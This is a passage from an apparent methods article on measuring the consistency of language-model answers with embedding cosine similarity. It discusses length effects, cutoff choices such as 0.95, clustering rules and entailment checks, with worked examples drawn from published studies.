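Whether this sensitivity to names is useful depends on the question. Two answers that name different designers for the same bridge contradict each other, so their similarity should be low. But names hardly matter when a tester asks for a short story twice. Anonymizing the text before embedding it, as the researchers suggest, would help with the stories but hide the contradiction about the designer.

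Swapping two names within an answer, as in the earlier Smith and Jones example, is probably harder to detect because only the order of the words changes.

### Why unrelated texts can score above 0.9

With some encoders, even unrelated texts have a cosine similarity above 0.9, because all the embeddings point in a narrow range of directions.

Suppose two unrelated texts have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosine is 0. If the encoder adds a third number, 3, to every vector, they become (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3). Their cosine is now 0.90, although the third number carries no information about either text. Even the opposite vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would now have a cosine of 0.80, so all the differences between texts have to fit between 0.80 and 1.

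*Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) measured crowding in a large collection of comments. The researchers also took 20,000 long comments and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words, to see how length affected the average similarity:

| Encoder | Random pairs | First 10 words | First 150 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.924 | 0.904 | 0.968 |
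| BGE | 0.520 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| mpnet | 0.111 | 0.125–0.151 at every length | 0.125–0.151 at every length |

A cosine similarity of 0.92 is ordinary for two random comments under DeBERTa but would be unusually high under mpnet, so any cutoff has to account for the embedding model.

Length matters because of the averaging in step 3. Suppose every token vector consists of a part that all tokens share and a random part. As an answer gets longer, the random parts increasingly cancel out and the shared part remains. If the shared part has a squared length of 1 and the random part has an average squared length of 10, two unrelated answers of $n$ tokens each have a cosine of about:

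$$\frac{1}{1 + 10/n}$$

This gives 0.50 for answers of 10 tokens and 0.91 for answers of 100. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) derives a general version of this result for crowded embeddings. In tests on the internal states of four language models that write code, the ratio of two texts' lengths explained 52–75% of the variation in one similarity measure.

A model that writes long answers could therefore look more consistent than one that writes short answers, even if its facts vary just as much. An encoder designed for whole sentences does not always prevent this, since BGE is one and still showed a large effect. Subtracting the average embedding from every vector removes much of the crowding, but DeBERTa's similarities still varied with length afterward.

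### Shared format and the choice of encoder

Lee and Park show how a shared format can look like consistency. They gave models everyday decisions faced by students, written in Korean, and repeated each one ten times. Some prompts told the model to separate facts, assumptions and feelings before deciding. Some asked for the answer in JSON, a format that labels each part of an answer with a fixed key. These are the average similarities for 12 models:

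| Instructions | Similarity to the average answer |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.960 |
| JSON only | 0.977 |
| Separate facts, assumptions and feelings | 0.981 |
| Both | 0.985 |

JSON had no statistically significant effect on consistency when Lee and Park removed the labels and punctuation that the answers shared before embedding them. The effect size (the difference in means divided by a standard deviation) was −0.20, compared with 1.875 when the labels and punctuation were included. Separating facts, assumptions and feelings still had a large effect after the removal, at 2.24.

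The encoder made just as much difference. Lee and Park found a clear benefit from their method with paraphrase-multilingual-mpnet-base-v2. With a MiniLM encoder, the effect size was 0.05, practically zero, so testing with MiniLM alone would not have shown the benefit. They explain that encoders optimized for English gave all the Korean answers cosine similarities near the maximum, which left almost no room for differences.

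Two answers can also have a high cosine similarity but different decisions. In another experiment, Lee and Park showed 16 older models their own previous answer and asked them to decide again. The embeddings of the facts and assumptions in the two answers had an average cosine similarity of 0.992, but the chosen action differed in 32.8% of cases. The embeddings left out the action, so the change would not have shown up even with a perfect encoder. Testers who care about the decision need to extract it and compare it separately.

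### ConsistencyAI

In *ConsistencyAI*, Banyas, Sharma and colleagues (2025) used embeddings to test whether language models give different people the same facts. The first version, published in October 2025, used 100 personas drawn at random from a large set of invented people that NVIDIA had modeled on the US population. Each prompt described a persona's age, sex, home, job, education and personality, and asked for five facts about a topic.

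The researchers asked 19 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1, about 15 topics. For each model and topic, they embedded the 100 answers and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair, which gives 4,950 pairs per topic and up to 74,250 per model. A model's score is the average similarity across all its usable pairs, so topics with more usable pairs count more.

Scores ranged from 0.7896 for Mixtral-8x7B to 0.9065 for Grok-3, with a mean of 0.8656. Answers about G7 leaders were the most alike, averaging 0.8953, and answers about the job market were the least alike, averaging 0.7865. Newer or more capable models did not reliably score higher. Grok-3 outscored Grok-4, and the small Claude 3.5 Haiku outscored Claude Opus 4.1.

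The latest version reports a run from November 2025 with 25 models and a partly different list of topics. Scores ranged from 0.6719 to 0.9137, with a mean of 0.8555. Housing costs had the lowest average, 0.8208, and the US trade deficit had the highest. Banyas and colleagues suggest that trade figures vary less because government agencies publish standard statistics, whereas housing costs differ by region and measure.

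A model can get a low score here even if its answers don't contradict each other. There are far more than five facts about housing, so two correct answers can have none in common. People in Texas and New York may also want different facts. In the first version, the small model Gemma-3-4B's answer to one persona was that older workers' labor force participation was rising steadily. Its answer to another was that participation had fallen during the pandemic and then recovered. The researchers treat this as a contradiction, but the second answer could just be more detailed.

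A high score also does not guarantee that the facts were the same. Every answer was laid out from "Fact 1" to "Fact 5", and a shared layout can raise the cosine. On the topic of powerful militaries, Claude 3.5 Haiku began all its answers with the same claim about the United States and scored 0.9554, the highest for any model and topic in the first version. The researchers describe their encoder only as a Sentence-BERT model, and these models can give very different cosines for the same pair of texts. Without a figure for unrelated answers, it is hard to tell how much agreement 0.86 represents.

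Failed replies also distorted some scores. In the latest version, Mistral-medium-3.1 scored 0.4880 on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, the lowest result for any model and topic, but 48 of its 100 replies were errors. If those errors stayed in the calculation, about half of the 4,950 pairs compared an error with a real answer. If such pairs had a cosine of 0.10, pairs of real answers averaged 0.87, and all the error messages were identical, the score would be 0.51. The errors could therefore explain nearly all of the low result.

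The latest version added two checks, entity overlap (the Jaccard index of named entities described earlier) and a control in which the researchers asked the same question repeatedly with the same persona. If personas affect answers, answers to different personas should be less alike than repeated answers to one persona.

This was true of 20 of the 25 models when measured by cosine similarity, but only 14 when measured by entity overlap. If personas made no difference and each model were equally likely to fall on either side, we would see 20 or more about once in 500 tries, and 14 or more about once in three. The cosine result is therefore good evidence that personas changed the answers, though not necessarily the facts in them. A persona could affect the tone, or lead the model to mention the user's job, without changing which people and places it named.

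### When different measures agree

The choice between cosine similarity and the Jaccard index appeared to reverse a result in *A Fixed-Budget, Cluster-Aware Standard for LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chacón Sartori and García, May 2026). The study compared two ways of selecting evidence for a language model that answers scientific questions, and a second model judged which evidence led to the better answer. The researchers sorted pairs of answers of similar length into four groups by similarity to see whether their own method won more often when the two answers were very different.

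For computer science, their method won 62.5% of the comparisons in the least similar group when they sorted by the Jaccard index, but only 45.8% when they sorted by cosine. For materials science, it won 60–66% however they sorted. They suggest that cosine separated the computer science answers less well because the cosines for those answers covered a narrower range (0.67 to 0.97) than those for materials science (0.53 to 1.00).

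A narrow range of cosines cannot be the whole explanation, because sorting into four groups depends only on their order, which a narrower range does not change. The narrow range matters only if the remaining differences reflect something other than content, such as phrasing. Chance is another possible explanation, because the Jaccard group contained only 24 pairs. If the cosine group was the same size, the two win rates differ by only four comparisons, 15 wins against 11.

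Other evidence is more favorable to embeddings. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) reached nearly the same conclusions with four similarity measures. In September and October 2026, five chatbot configurations scored 40 presidential actions and 15 imagined reforms twice a day for 30 days, and explained each score in a short comment. Vasilyev averaged one chatbot's comments on an item and searched all of another chatbot's comments with the result. If two chatbots give similar reasons, the search should find the comments on the same item first.

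One measure compared how often each word occurred. The other three were cosine similarities between embeddings from jina-embeddings-v5-text-small, harrier-oss-v1-270m and granite-embedding-97m-multilingual-r2. All four measures ranked the pairs of chatbots in a similar order, with correlations between measures of 0.84 to 0.98.

This was a relatively easy test for all the measures. Comments on different presidential actions have different topics, which both words and embeddings reflect well. The comments were also short, at no more than about 100 characters, and averaging 30 of them reduced the effect of differences in phrasing. The measures also did not have to detect contradictions. A comment praising an action and one condemning it could both count as successful finds, because both are about the same action.

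The one clear disagreement, over the imagined reforms, fits this explanation. Comments on the reforms had more in common than comments on the actions, since many discussed growth, institutions and long-term costs. On a scale where 1 means the search always put the right comments first, word frequency scored 0.80 for both actions and reforms. The encoders scored 0.80 to 0.84 for actions but 0.74 to 0.77 for reforms. When the topics were close, the comments were easier to tell apart by their specific terms than by their general meaning.

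Embeddings can also pick up differences in method within a single topic. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) sampled pairs of solutions to the same math problem and used DeepSeek-V3.2 to judge whether they took the same approach. The judgments matched the cosine ranking for 83.9% of the pairs. Agreement rose from 75.0% for the shortest solutions to 92.2% for the longest, so cosines do not always become less useful as texts get longer.

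However, errors were more common among the high-similarity pairs. The judge agreed that 90.6% of the low-similarity pairs used different approaches, but that only 77.2% of the high-similarity pairs used the same one. More than a fifth of the high-similarity pairs were therefore mismatched, although the researchers write that the embedding rarely marks different solutions as similar. In a consistency test, errors of this kind hide contradictions. The comparison would also miss cases where two solutions use the same approach but reach different answers.

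### Length-aware cosine

Some testers adjust the cosine when two answers differ greatly in length. In *StateSwap* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), researchers altered a model's internal state while it answered multiple-choice questions, and compared its answers before and after. They were concerned that the alteration might produce long, rambling answers that still got a high cosine because they stayed on topic. They therefore multiplied the cosine by the ratio of the lengths:

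$$\text{LAC}(r, \tilde{r}) = \cos(e_r, e_{\tilde{r}}) \times \frac{\min(|r|, |\tilde{r}|)}{\max(|r|, |\tilde{r}|)}$$

Here $r$ and $\tilde{r}$ are the two answers, $e_r$ and $e_{\tilde{r}}$ are their embeddings, and $|r|$ and $|\tilde{r}|$ are their lengths in characters. If the cosine is 0.90 and the answers have 400 and 500 characters, the adjusted score is 0.90 × 0.80, or 0.72.

The length adjustment suits tests in which a large change in length suggests a problem. It works badly when a short answer and a long one can both be right. "1932" has 4 characters and "The bridge opened in 1932." has 26, so their adjusted score cannot exceed 4/26, or about 0.15, although they agree. "It opened in 1932." and "It opened in 1923." both have 18 characters, so the adjustment does not lower their cosine similarity, although they contradict each other.

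The adjustment also does not correct for the way similarity scores rise as texts get longer. Two unrelated 150-word answers have a length ratio close to 1, so they would still score about 0.97 under DeBERTa.

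## Choosing a cutoff such as 0.95 cosine similarity

Cosine similarity is a continuous measure, so a tester who wants a yes or no for each pair of answers has to choose a cutoff. The consistency score is then the pass rate, which is the share of pairs that reach the cutoff.

A cosine similarity of 0.95 means that the embeddings of two answers point in directions about 18 degrees apart. It does not mean that the answers are 95% the same or that there is a 95% chance they agree.

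### How a cutoff changes a ranking

Suppose a tester compares five pairs of answers from each of two models:

- **Model X:** 0.96, 0.96, 0.96, 0.70, 0.70
- **Model Y:** 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93, 0.93

| Cutoff | Pass rate of X | Pass rate of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.97 | 0% | 0% |

Y scores 100% with a cutoff of 0.90 and 0% with a cutoff of 0.95, while X scores 60% with either because none of its similarities lie between them. Y has the higher average similarity, 0.93 compared with 0.856 for X. To tell which model is more consistent, the tester would have to know how answers with a similarity of 0.93 typically differ. Y is more consistent if they give the same facts in different words, but if they give different dates, Y contradicts itself every time.

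A cutoff can also exaggerate or hide a small change. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) put 30 questions and several rewordings of each to 42 models, with 20 answers to every wording. Answers to different wordings were on average only 0.04 less similar than answers to the same wording. Suppose such a drop takes the average from 0.90 to 0.86, and the similarities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04:

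| Cutoff | Pass rate, same wording | Pass rate, different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 100% | 99.7% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 11% | 1% |

The same drop looks like a large effect at 0.90 and like no effect at 0.75.

### What an average says about the pass rate

Some studies report only an average similarity, which limits the possible pass rates, but often not by much. We write $m$ for the average, $t$ for the cutoff and $p$ for the pass rate, and we assume that all similarities lie between 0 and 1.

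The pass rate is highest when passing pairs only just pass and the others are as low as possible. Passing pairs contribute at least $t$ each and the others at least 0, so $m \geq pt$. The pass rate is lowest when passing pairs reach 1 and the others only just fail. Then passing pairs contribute at most 1 each and the others less than $t$, so $m \leq p + (1-p)t$. Solving both for $p$ gives:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{m-t}{1-t}\right) \leq p \leq \min\left(1,\ \frac{m}{t}\right)$$

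If the average similarity is 0.89 and the cutoff is 0.95, the pass rate can be anywhere from 0% to about 94%. It is 0% if every pair scores 0.89, and about 94% if the passing pairs all score exactly 0.95 and the rest score 0. With a cutoff of 0.80, the same average means the pass rate is at least 45%.

Answers to the same question rarely have a similarity of 0, so the upper limit on the share of pairs that reach the cutoff is usually lower. If no pair scores below $f$, the limit is $(m-f)/(t-f)$, where $m$ is the average similarity and $t$ is the cutoff. For an average of 0.89 and a cutoff of 0.95, the limit is 87% if $f$ is 0.50 and 60% if $f$ is 0.80.

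In the first version of *ConsistencyAI*, the models' average scores ranged from 0.7896 to 0.9065. These averages do not determine how the models would rank by pass rate at a cutoff of 0.95, because the lowest-scoring model's pass rate could be as high as 83% and the highest-scoring model's could be 0.

### Chains and clusters

If answer P means the same as Q, and Q means the same as R, then P means the same as R. Passing a cutoff does not work this way. If P and Q are 18.2 degrees apart, and so are Q and R, then P and R can be 36.4 degrees apart. For two links with a cosine of 0.95, the cosine between the ends can be as low as:

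$$2 \times 0.95^2 - 1 = 0.805$$

After three links, it can be as low as 0.58.

This matters when testers sort answers into clusters that are supposed to share a meaning. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Evaluating Consistencies in LLM responses through a Semantic Clustering of Question Answering*, define consistency as the share of answer pairs that end up in the same cluster. Suppose the similarities are 0.97 for P and Q, 0.96 for Q and R, and 0.88 for P and R. With a cutoff of 0.95, the score depends on the rule for merging clusters:

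| Rule | Clusters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count passing pairs, without clusters | none | 67% |
| Merge if any pair between the clusters passes (single linkage) | PQR | 100% |
| Merge if the average of those pairs passes (average linkage) | PQ and R | 33% |
| Merge only if all those pairs pass (complete linkage) | PQ and R | 33% |

Average linkage excludes R because R's average similarity to P and Q is 0.92. At a cutoff of 0.90, average linkage would include R, but complete linkage still would not.

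*SINdex* (Abdaljalil, Kurban and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with six answers to a question about the third planet from the sun. Three answers say or suggest Earth, two say Saturn and one says Mars. Average linkage produced those three clusters. A method that requires each answer to entail the other produced five, partly because "The answer is Saturn" does not imply "It is not Earth, it's Saturn". By Lee and Kim's definition, the three clusters give a score of 4/15 (27%) and the five give 1/15 (7%). Lee and Kim used two-way entailment, so their scores have no cosine cutoff but still depend on the clustering rule.

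The order of the answers can also affect the clusters. The pseudocode in *SINdex* takes the answers one at a time and adds each to the first cluster that is close enough on average. It would group P with Q if it received P, Q and R in that order, but Q with R if the order were reversed.

### Three levels of strictness

Patwardhan and colleagues show how much a verdict can depend on the cutoff. Besides the Jaccard index and cosine similarity, they compared repeated answers to their 40 cybersecurity questions with Sequence Matcher, a Python tool that looks for matching stretches of text, and Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other. They put all four on a scale from 0 to 100 and set three levels of cutoff:

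| Indicator | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Cosine similarity | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Sequence Matcher | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Levenshtein | 20 | 40 | 60 |

The last two have lower cutoffs because they penalize answers that say the same thing in a different order. The researchers give no reason for the particular numbers. These are the average scores on the 33 information questions:

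| Model | Jaccard | Cosine | Sequence Matcher | Levenshtein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 89.8 | 89.3 | 30.2 | 46.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 30.8 | 50.6 |
| Gemini | 86.6 | 82.1 | 10.2 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3 | 85.0 | 81.2 | 14.2 | 33.9 |
| Cohere | 79.5 | 81.0 | 13.3 | 33.4 |

At the low level, every model passed under at least one version of the rule. At the medium level, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 passed when a pair had to reach two of the four cutoffs. Gemini passed only when one was enough, so its result at that level depends on how many cutoffs the rule requires. No model passed at the high level.

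The seven questions about situations produced less similar answers, with average cosines of 72.6 to 81.8. At the medium level, only GPT-4o mini passed, and only when one indicator was enough to pass.

The averages explain some of these verdicts. No model's average reaches the high cutoff for any indicator. At the low level, three models average between 10 and 14 on Sequence Matcher, well below the cutoff of 20, so they were unlikely to pass on all four indicators. Gemini's average cosine of 82.1 is above the medium cutoff of 80, but by the formula above, this guarantees only that at least about 11% of pairs pass.

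The requirement that 80% of a question's pairs and 80% of a model's questions pass adds two further cutoffs. With 33 questions, 27 have to pass. Suppose each question has ten pairs:

- One model passes on eight pairs for 27 questions and on none for the other six. It passes on 216 of 330 pairs, or 65%, and counts as consistent.
- Another passes on all ten pairs for 26 questions and on seven pairs for the other seven. It passes on 309 of 330 pairs, or 94%, and counts as inconsistent.

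With only seven situational questions, a model needs six, so a single question can decide the verdict.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not say what their Jaccard sets contain. The scores look too high for sets of words. Two answers with a score of 90 would share nine-tenths of their distinct words, whereas the repeated answers in Bendre and colleagues' study shared about a third of their tokens. Sets of characters would fit better, because almost any two long English texts use the same letters and punctuation marks. In that case, a Jaccard cutoff of 70, 80 or 90 would be a poor test of whether two answers agree. The study does not name an encoder either, so its cosines may compare word counts instead of embeddings.

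The pass rule is also unclear. The text requires each pair to pass on a chosen number of indicators, but the printed algorithm counts the passing pairs separately for each indicator and seems to require every count to exceed 80% of the pairs. Suppose a question has ten pairs, and each of the four indicators fails on just one pair, with no two failing on the same pair. Every indicator passes on nine pairs, so the question is consistent under the algorithm. But only six pairs pass on all four indicators, so the question is inconsistent under the text's strictest rule. The published results follow the text, since they vary the number of indicators from one to four.

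The text also states that GPT-4o mini scored higher on the two indicators that depend on order and that GPT-3.5 scored higher on the other two, but the average scores show the reverse.

### Where 0.95 is severe and where it is empty

No model passed the high level of that test, which had a cosine cutoff of 0.90, so raising the cutoff to 0.95 would not have changed that result. In another study, nearly every pair of answers would have passed at 0.95.

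Garrachón Ruiz, de la Rosa and Borrajo (2024), in *TRIM*, asked 20 knowledge questions ten times each, using the setting that makes a model's choice of words least random. They compared the later answers to each question with the first:

| Measure | Average |
|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 0.87 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.83 |
| METEOR (matching words, with some allowance for variation) | 0.83 |
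| BLEU (shared short phrases) | 0.77 |

An average that rounds to 1.00 is at least 0.995, so by the formula above, at least 90% of the pairs must have reached a similarity of 0.95, even though the wording varied considerably.

Garrachón Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the answers kept their meaning. That is plausible for repeated answers to simple questions, but an encoder that gives nearly every pair a high score would produce the same result. The researchers also compared full texts with versions that left out words such as "the" and "and". The average cosine between embeddings from the language model RoBERTa was 0.9992. They give no figure for conflicting or unrelated answers. If unrelated texts score as high with RoBERTa as with DeBERTa, for which random comments averaged 0.92, even answers to different questions might often reach 0.95.

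*Semantic Variability of Replies Across LLMs* (2026) compared 100 conversational replies to the same message. The average similarity was 0.72 to 0.80 between replies from the same model and 0.44 to 0.60 between replies from different models. A cutoff of 0.95 would probably fail most of these pairs, although two different replies in a conversation can both be suitable.

### Whether anyone has justified 0.95

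*SINdex* gives the most detailed defense of 0.95 for comparing model answers. Abdaljalil and colleagues wanted to detect false answers, on the theory that a model will answer differently each time when it doesn't know something. They took 400 questions from each of four test sets and had small models from the Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon families answer each question ten times. They clustered the answers, calculated an inconsistency score from the clusters, and tested how well the score predicted whether another answer from the same model, generated with little randomness, was wrong.

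Cutoffs of 0.70, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 were tested with Llama-2-13b-chat, and higher cutoffs gave better predictions on all four test sets. Cutoffs above 0.95 were tested only on TriviaQA, where predictions got worse because the clusters began to separate answers that differed only in phrasing.

This shows that 0.95 worked best for predicting errors in that test, but not that answers above 0.95 agree. Even the evidence about errors is partly circular, because the researchers judged whether an answer was correct by comparing it with the answer key using the same encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, and the same cutoff of 0.95. One TriviaQA question asks which song Audrey Hepburn sang in *Breakfast at Tiffany's*. A full-sentence reply naming "Moon River" could fall below 0.95 and count as wrong. If changing a digit barely changes the embedding, the method could both accept a wrong answer as correct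 and put conflicting answers in the same cluster.

The cutoff also applies to the question and answer together, because the researchers joined the question to each answer before embedding it for clustering. All the texts for one question therefore had a long passage in common. Suppose the question has ten tokens that share one vector in both texts, and each answer has two tokens that share a vector at right angles to the question's and the other answer's. If every vector has length 1, averaging the token vectors in each text gives a cosine of 100/104, or 0.96, so two unrelated answers would pass a 0.95 cutoff. Real encoders adjust each token's vector to its context, so the effect will vary, but a cutoff for questions and answers together does not carry over to answers alone.

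Abdaljalil and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed cutoff may group too many or too few answers together in other settings, and suggest choosing it from the data. There seems to be no published evidence that two answers begin to mean the same thing at a similarity of 0.95.

### How other studies chose their numbers

Some cutoffs have even less justification. *How LLMs Fail to Support Fact-Checking* (2025) uses 0.5 to decide whether two headlines match, on the grounds that it is a "generous middle ground" between 0 and 1. But an encoder's scores may not be centered on 0.5. Random pairs of comments averaged 0.52 with BGE, so a 0.5 cutoff could accept about half of all unrelated pairs.

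The choice of cutoff depends as much on the task as on the encoder. *Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (Yoon and Lee, 2026) used all-mpnet-base-v2 with a cutoff of 0.55 to check whether a rewritten research request covered what a user needed. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) used the same encoder with a cutoff of 0.8124 to avoid collecting several versions of the same statement.

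The researchers set the second cutoff by having GPT-4.1 reword each of 30 statements 50 times and calculating the similarity of every pair of versions. Only 5% of the pairs scored below 0.8124, so they kept a new statement only if its similarity to those already collected was below that. They concluded that at most 5% of the statements they kept would be redundant. This does not follow, because the share also depends on how many of the candidates were redundant. If 900 of 1,000 candidates are redundant and 5% of those are kept, the collection contains 45 redundant statements. Even if all 100 new statements are kept too, 31% of the collection is redundant.

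A tester also needs pairs that differ in meaning, to find out how often a cutoff wrongly accepts them. *SPARTA* (2025) tested cutoffs on pairs that people had labeled as paraphrases or not, using embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The researchers first tried cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, then used smaller steps around the best one, 0.8. They compared the cutoffs by F1, which balances precision (the share of accepted pairs that are real paraphrases) against recall (the share of real paraphrases that are accepted). They chose 0.825 for its higher precision, but that was still only 0.671, so about a third of the accepted pairs were not paraphrases.

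### Two studies that varied the cutoff

Researchers sometimes test a cutoff by repeating an analysis with several values. Two studies from 2026 did this with apparently opposite results.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied the consistency of people who rate the output of language models. They looked for similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted the ratings as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points out of 100. For a dataset called PRISM, the cutoff for "similar" hardly mattered:

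| Cutoff | Similar pairs | Inconsistent pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60,557 | 32,721 | 54.0% |
| 0.70 | 51,749 | 28,195 | 54.5% |
| 0.80 | 46,026 | 25,234 | 54.8% |
| 0.90 | 43,933 | 24,138 | 54.9% |
| 0.95 | 43,645 | 23,998 | 55.0% |
| 1.00 | 26,582 | 14,576 | 54.8% |

Part of the reason is that most of the pairs were very similar. Of the pairs at 0.60 or above, 72% also reached 0.95. The remaining pairs were inconsistent at nearly the same rate. Lowering the cutoff from 0.70 to 0.60, for example, adds 8,808 pairs, of which 51% were inconsistent. In the other dataset, PluriHarms, the rate was 37.3% at a cutoff of 0.60 and 35.7% at 0.70. No pairs in that dataset reached 0.80, so a cutoff of 0.95 would have left none to analyze.

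The choice of what to compare affected the inconsistency rate far more than the cutoff did. The main analysis of PRISM reports 683 pairs, 20% of them inconsistent, compared with about 55% in the table. This smaller set apparently required the models' responses to match as well as the prompts. People have good reason to rate different responses to the same prompt differently.

Brackin (2026), in *Privacy Washing*, looked for contradictions within companies' privacy policies, such as a promise not to share data followed by a description of sharing it. A program paired promises with practices and discarded pairs with a similarity below 0.50. A panel of three language models then judged pairs that had passed this and other filters. Brackin calculated what a higher cutoff would have done to the results for policies collected in 2026 and 2015:

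| Cutoff | 2026: judged | 2026: confirmed | 2026: rate | 2015: judged | 2015: confirmed | 2015: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 293 | 32 | 10.9% | 663 | 79 | 11.9% |
| 0.55 | 168 | 19 | 11.3% | 394 | 53 | 13.5% |
| 0.60 | 89 | 8 | 9.0% | 206 | 35 | 17.0% |

Raising the cutoff by 0.05 would have missed 41% of the confirmed contradictions in the newer policies and 33% in the older ones. A later run without this cutoff, using different models, confirmed pairs below 0.50 at a similar rate to pairs above it. Including the pairs below 0.50 raised the share of companies with a contradiction in the newer policies from 13.0% to 20.3%.

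One result is about a rate and the other is about a count, so they conflict less than they seem to. In PRISM, the number of inconsistent pairs also fell by more than half as the cutoff rose from 0.60 to 1.00. In the newer privacy policies, the rate hardly changed between 0.50 and 0.55. Researchers may therefore get a stable estimate of how common something is among similar texts, but they will miss many cases if they are trying to find them all.

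Neither result shows that a consistency score is independent of the cutoff. Both studies used similarity to select pairs of texts, and people's ratings or a panel's verdicts to decide whether the texts in a pair conflicted. Raising the cutoff therefore removed pairs from both the numerator and the denominator. In a pass rate, the total number of pairs is fixed and the cutoff determines which ones pass, so a higher cutoff cannot increase the score.

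### Calibrating a cutoff

A tester can choose a cutoff on evidence by checking it against people's judgments:

1. Collect pairs of answers from the kinds of models and questions in the test, and have people label each pair as agreeing or conflicting.
2. For a range of cutoffs, calculate the share of agreeing pairs that fail and the share of conflicting pairs that pass. Plot both.
3. Choose a cutoff using one set of questions.
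4. Measure both error rates again on different questions.
5. Report the pass rate at every cutoff, with the chosen one marked.

Suppose people label 120 pairs as agreeing and 80 as conflicting. The last column shows the pass rate that the same error rates would give a model whose answers really agree in 90% of pairs:

| Cutoff | Agreeing pairs that fail | Conflicting pairs that pass | Pass rate of the 90% model |
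|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 6 (5%) | 56 (70%) | 92.5% |
| 0.85 | 12 (10%) | 40 (50%) | 86% |
| 0.90 | 30 (25%) | 20 (25%) | 70% |
| 0.95 | 72 (60%) | 8 (10%) | 37% |

At a cutoff of 0.95, the model's pass rate is 37%, because most pairs of answers that agree are worded too differently to pass. At 0.80, the pass rate is close to the true agreement rate, but only because the disagreeing pairs that pass roughly offset the agreeing pairs that fail. If only 50% of pairs agreed, the pass rate at 0.80 would still be 82.5%.

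The best cutoff depends on which error does more harm. Someone who uses the score to select answers for human review may prefer 0.95, since the fewest conflicting answers pass it. Comparing models requires both error rates to be low, and none of these cutoffs achieves that. If conflicting answers are often as similar as agreeing ones, as when two answers differ only in a date, the tester needs a different measure.

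The tester should check the cutoff on new questions because the best of several cutoffs usually looks better on the sample used to choose it than it does elsewhere. The tester should split the data by question, because pairs of answers to one question share answers and tend to succeed or fail together. The samples also need to be large enough to estimate error rates usefully. If 8 of 80 conflicting pairs pass the cutoff, the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 19%, even if the pairs are independent.

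A cutoff calibrated on one kind of question may not work for another. *Estimating LLM Consistency* (2025) compared four automatic similarity measures with people's ratings of pairs of answers. No single measure matched the ratings best for every dataset and model. The measures matched the ratings better for CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, than for LMSYS, which has more open-ended prompts. A tester who changes the encoder or the type of question should therefore recalibrate the cutoff.

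Reporting the pass rate at every cutoff shows readers how much the result depends on the choice. It also gives them the average similarity, which equals the area under the curve of pass rates if all similarities lie between 0 and 1. Model X's curve is at 100% up to 0.70 and at 60% from there to 0.96, so its average is 0.70 + 0.26 × 0.60, or 0.856. Model Y's curve is at 100% up to 0.93 and then drops to 0, so its average is 0.93. The choice of cutoff can reverse the ranking of two models only if their curves cross. These curves cross at 0.93. Y has the higher pass rate at cutoffs above 0.70 and up to 0.93, and X has the higher one from there to 0.96.

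## Checking the comparison with entailment models, model judges and people

If no cutoff separates agreeing answers from conflicting ones, the tester needs an indicator that compares what the answers claim. Entailment models and language models can both do this. Both kinds of model process the two answers together, whereas an encoder embeds each one separately. They make mistakes, so people have to check a sample of their verdicts.

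### Two-way entailment

Testers who use entailment models to filter reworded questions can compare answers in the same way. Two answers count as equivalent if each follows from the other.

If "it" means the bridge, "It opened in 1932" and "The bridge opened in 1932" follow from each other, and "It opened in 1923" contradicts both. The answer "1932" is harder to compare unless the model also receives the question, because a number alone is not a claim.

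The two-way rule is strict. Here is how it and two looser rules treat five answers when a tester compares each with "It opened in 1932":

| Other answer | Each follows from the other | At least one follows from the other | No contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1932. | pass | pass | pass |
| It opened in 1932, after nine years of work. | fail | pass | pass |
| It opened in the 1930s. | fail | pass | pass |
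| I do not know. | fail | fail | pass |
| It opened in 1923. | fail | fail | fail |

In the second row, the long answer implies the short one, but the short one omits the nine years of work. The two-way rule therefore rejects a pair that agrees on the date. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two answers list the key traits of mammals and fail only because one adds "like humans and dogs". A looser rule accepts this pair, but it also accepts vague answers.

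Entailment models also reject pairs that should pass even under the strict rule. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, tested them on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The average similarity was only 0.29, and it was 0.27 when they compared a full sentence with a bare answer such as "Paris". A general-purpose encoder had the opposite problem, with an average cosine of 0.91 for pairs in which only the key fact differed.

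Two-way entailment is also slow. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so the entailment model has to run 90 times, while an encoder runs ten times.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes three steps: collect several answers to a question, group those that mean the same, and calculate the entropy of the groups. In its simplest form, the formula is:

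$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

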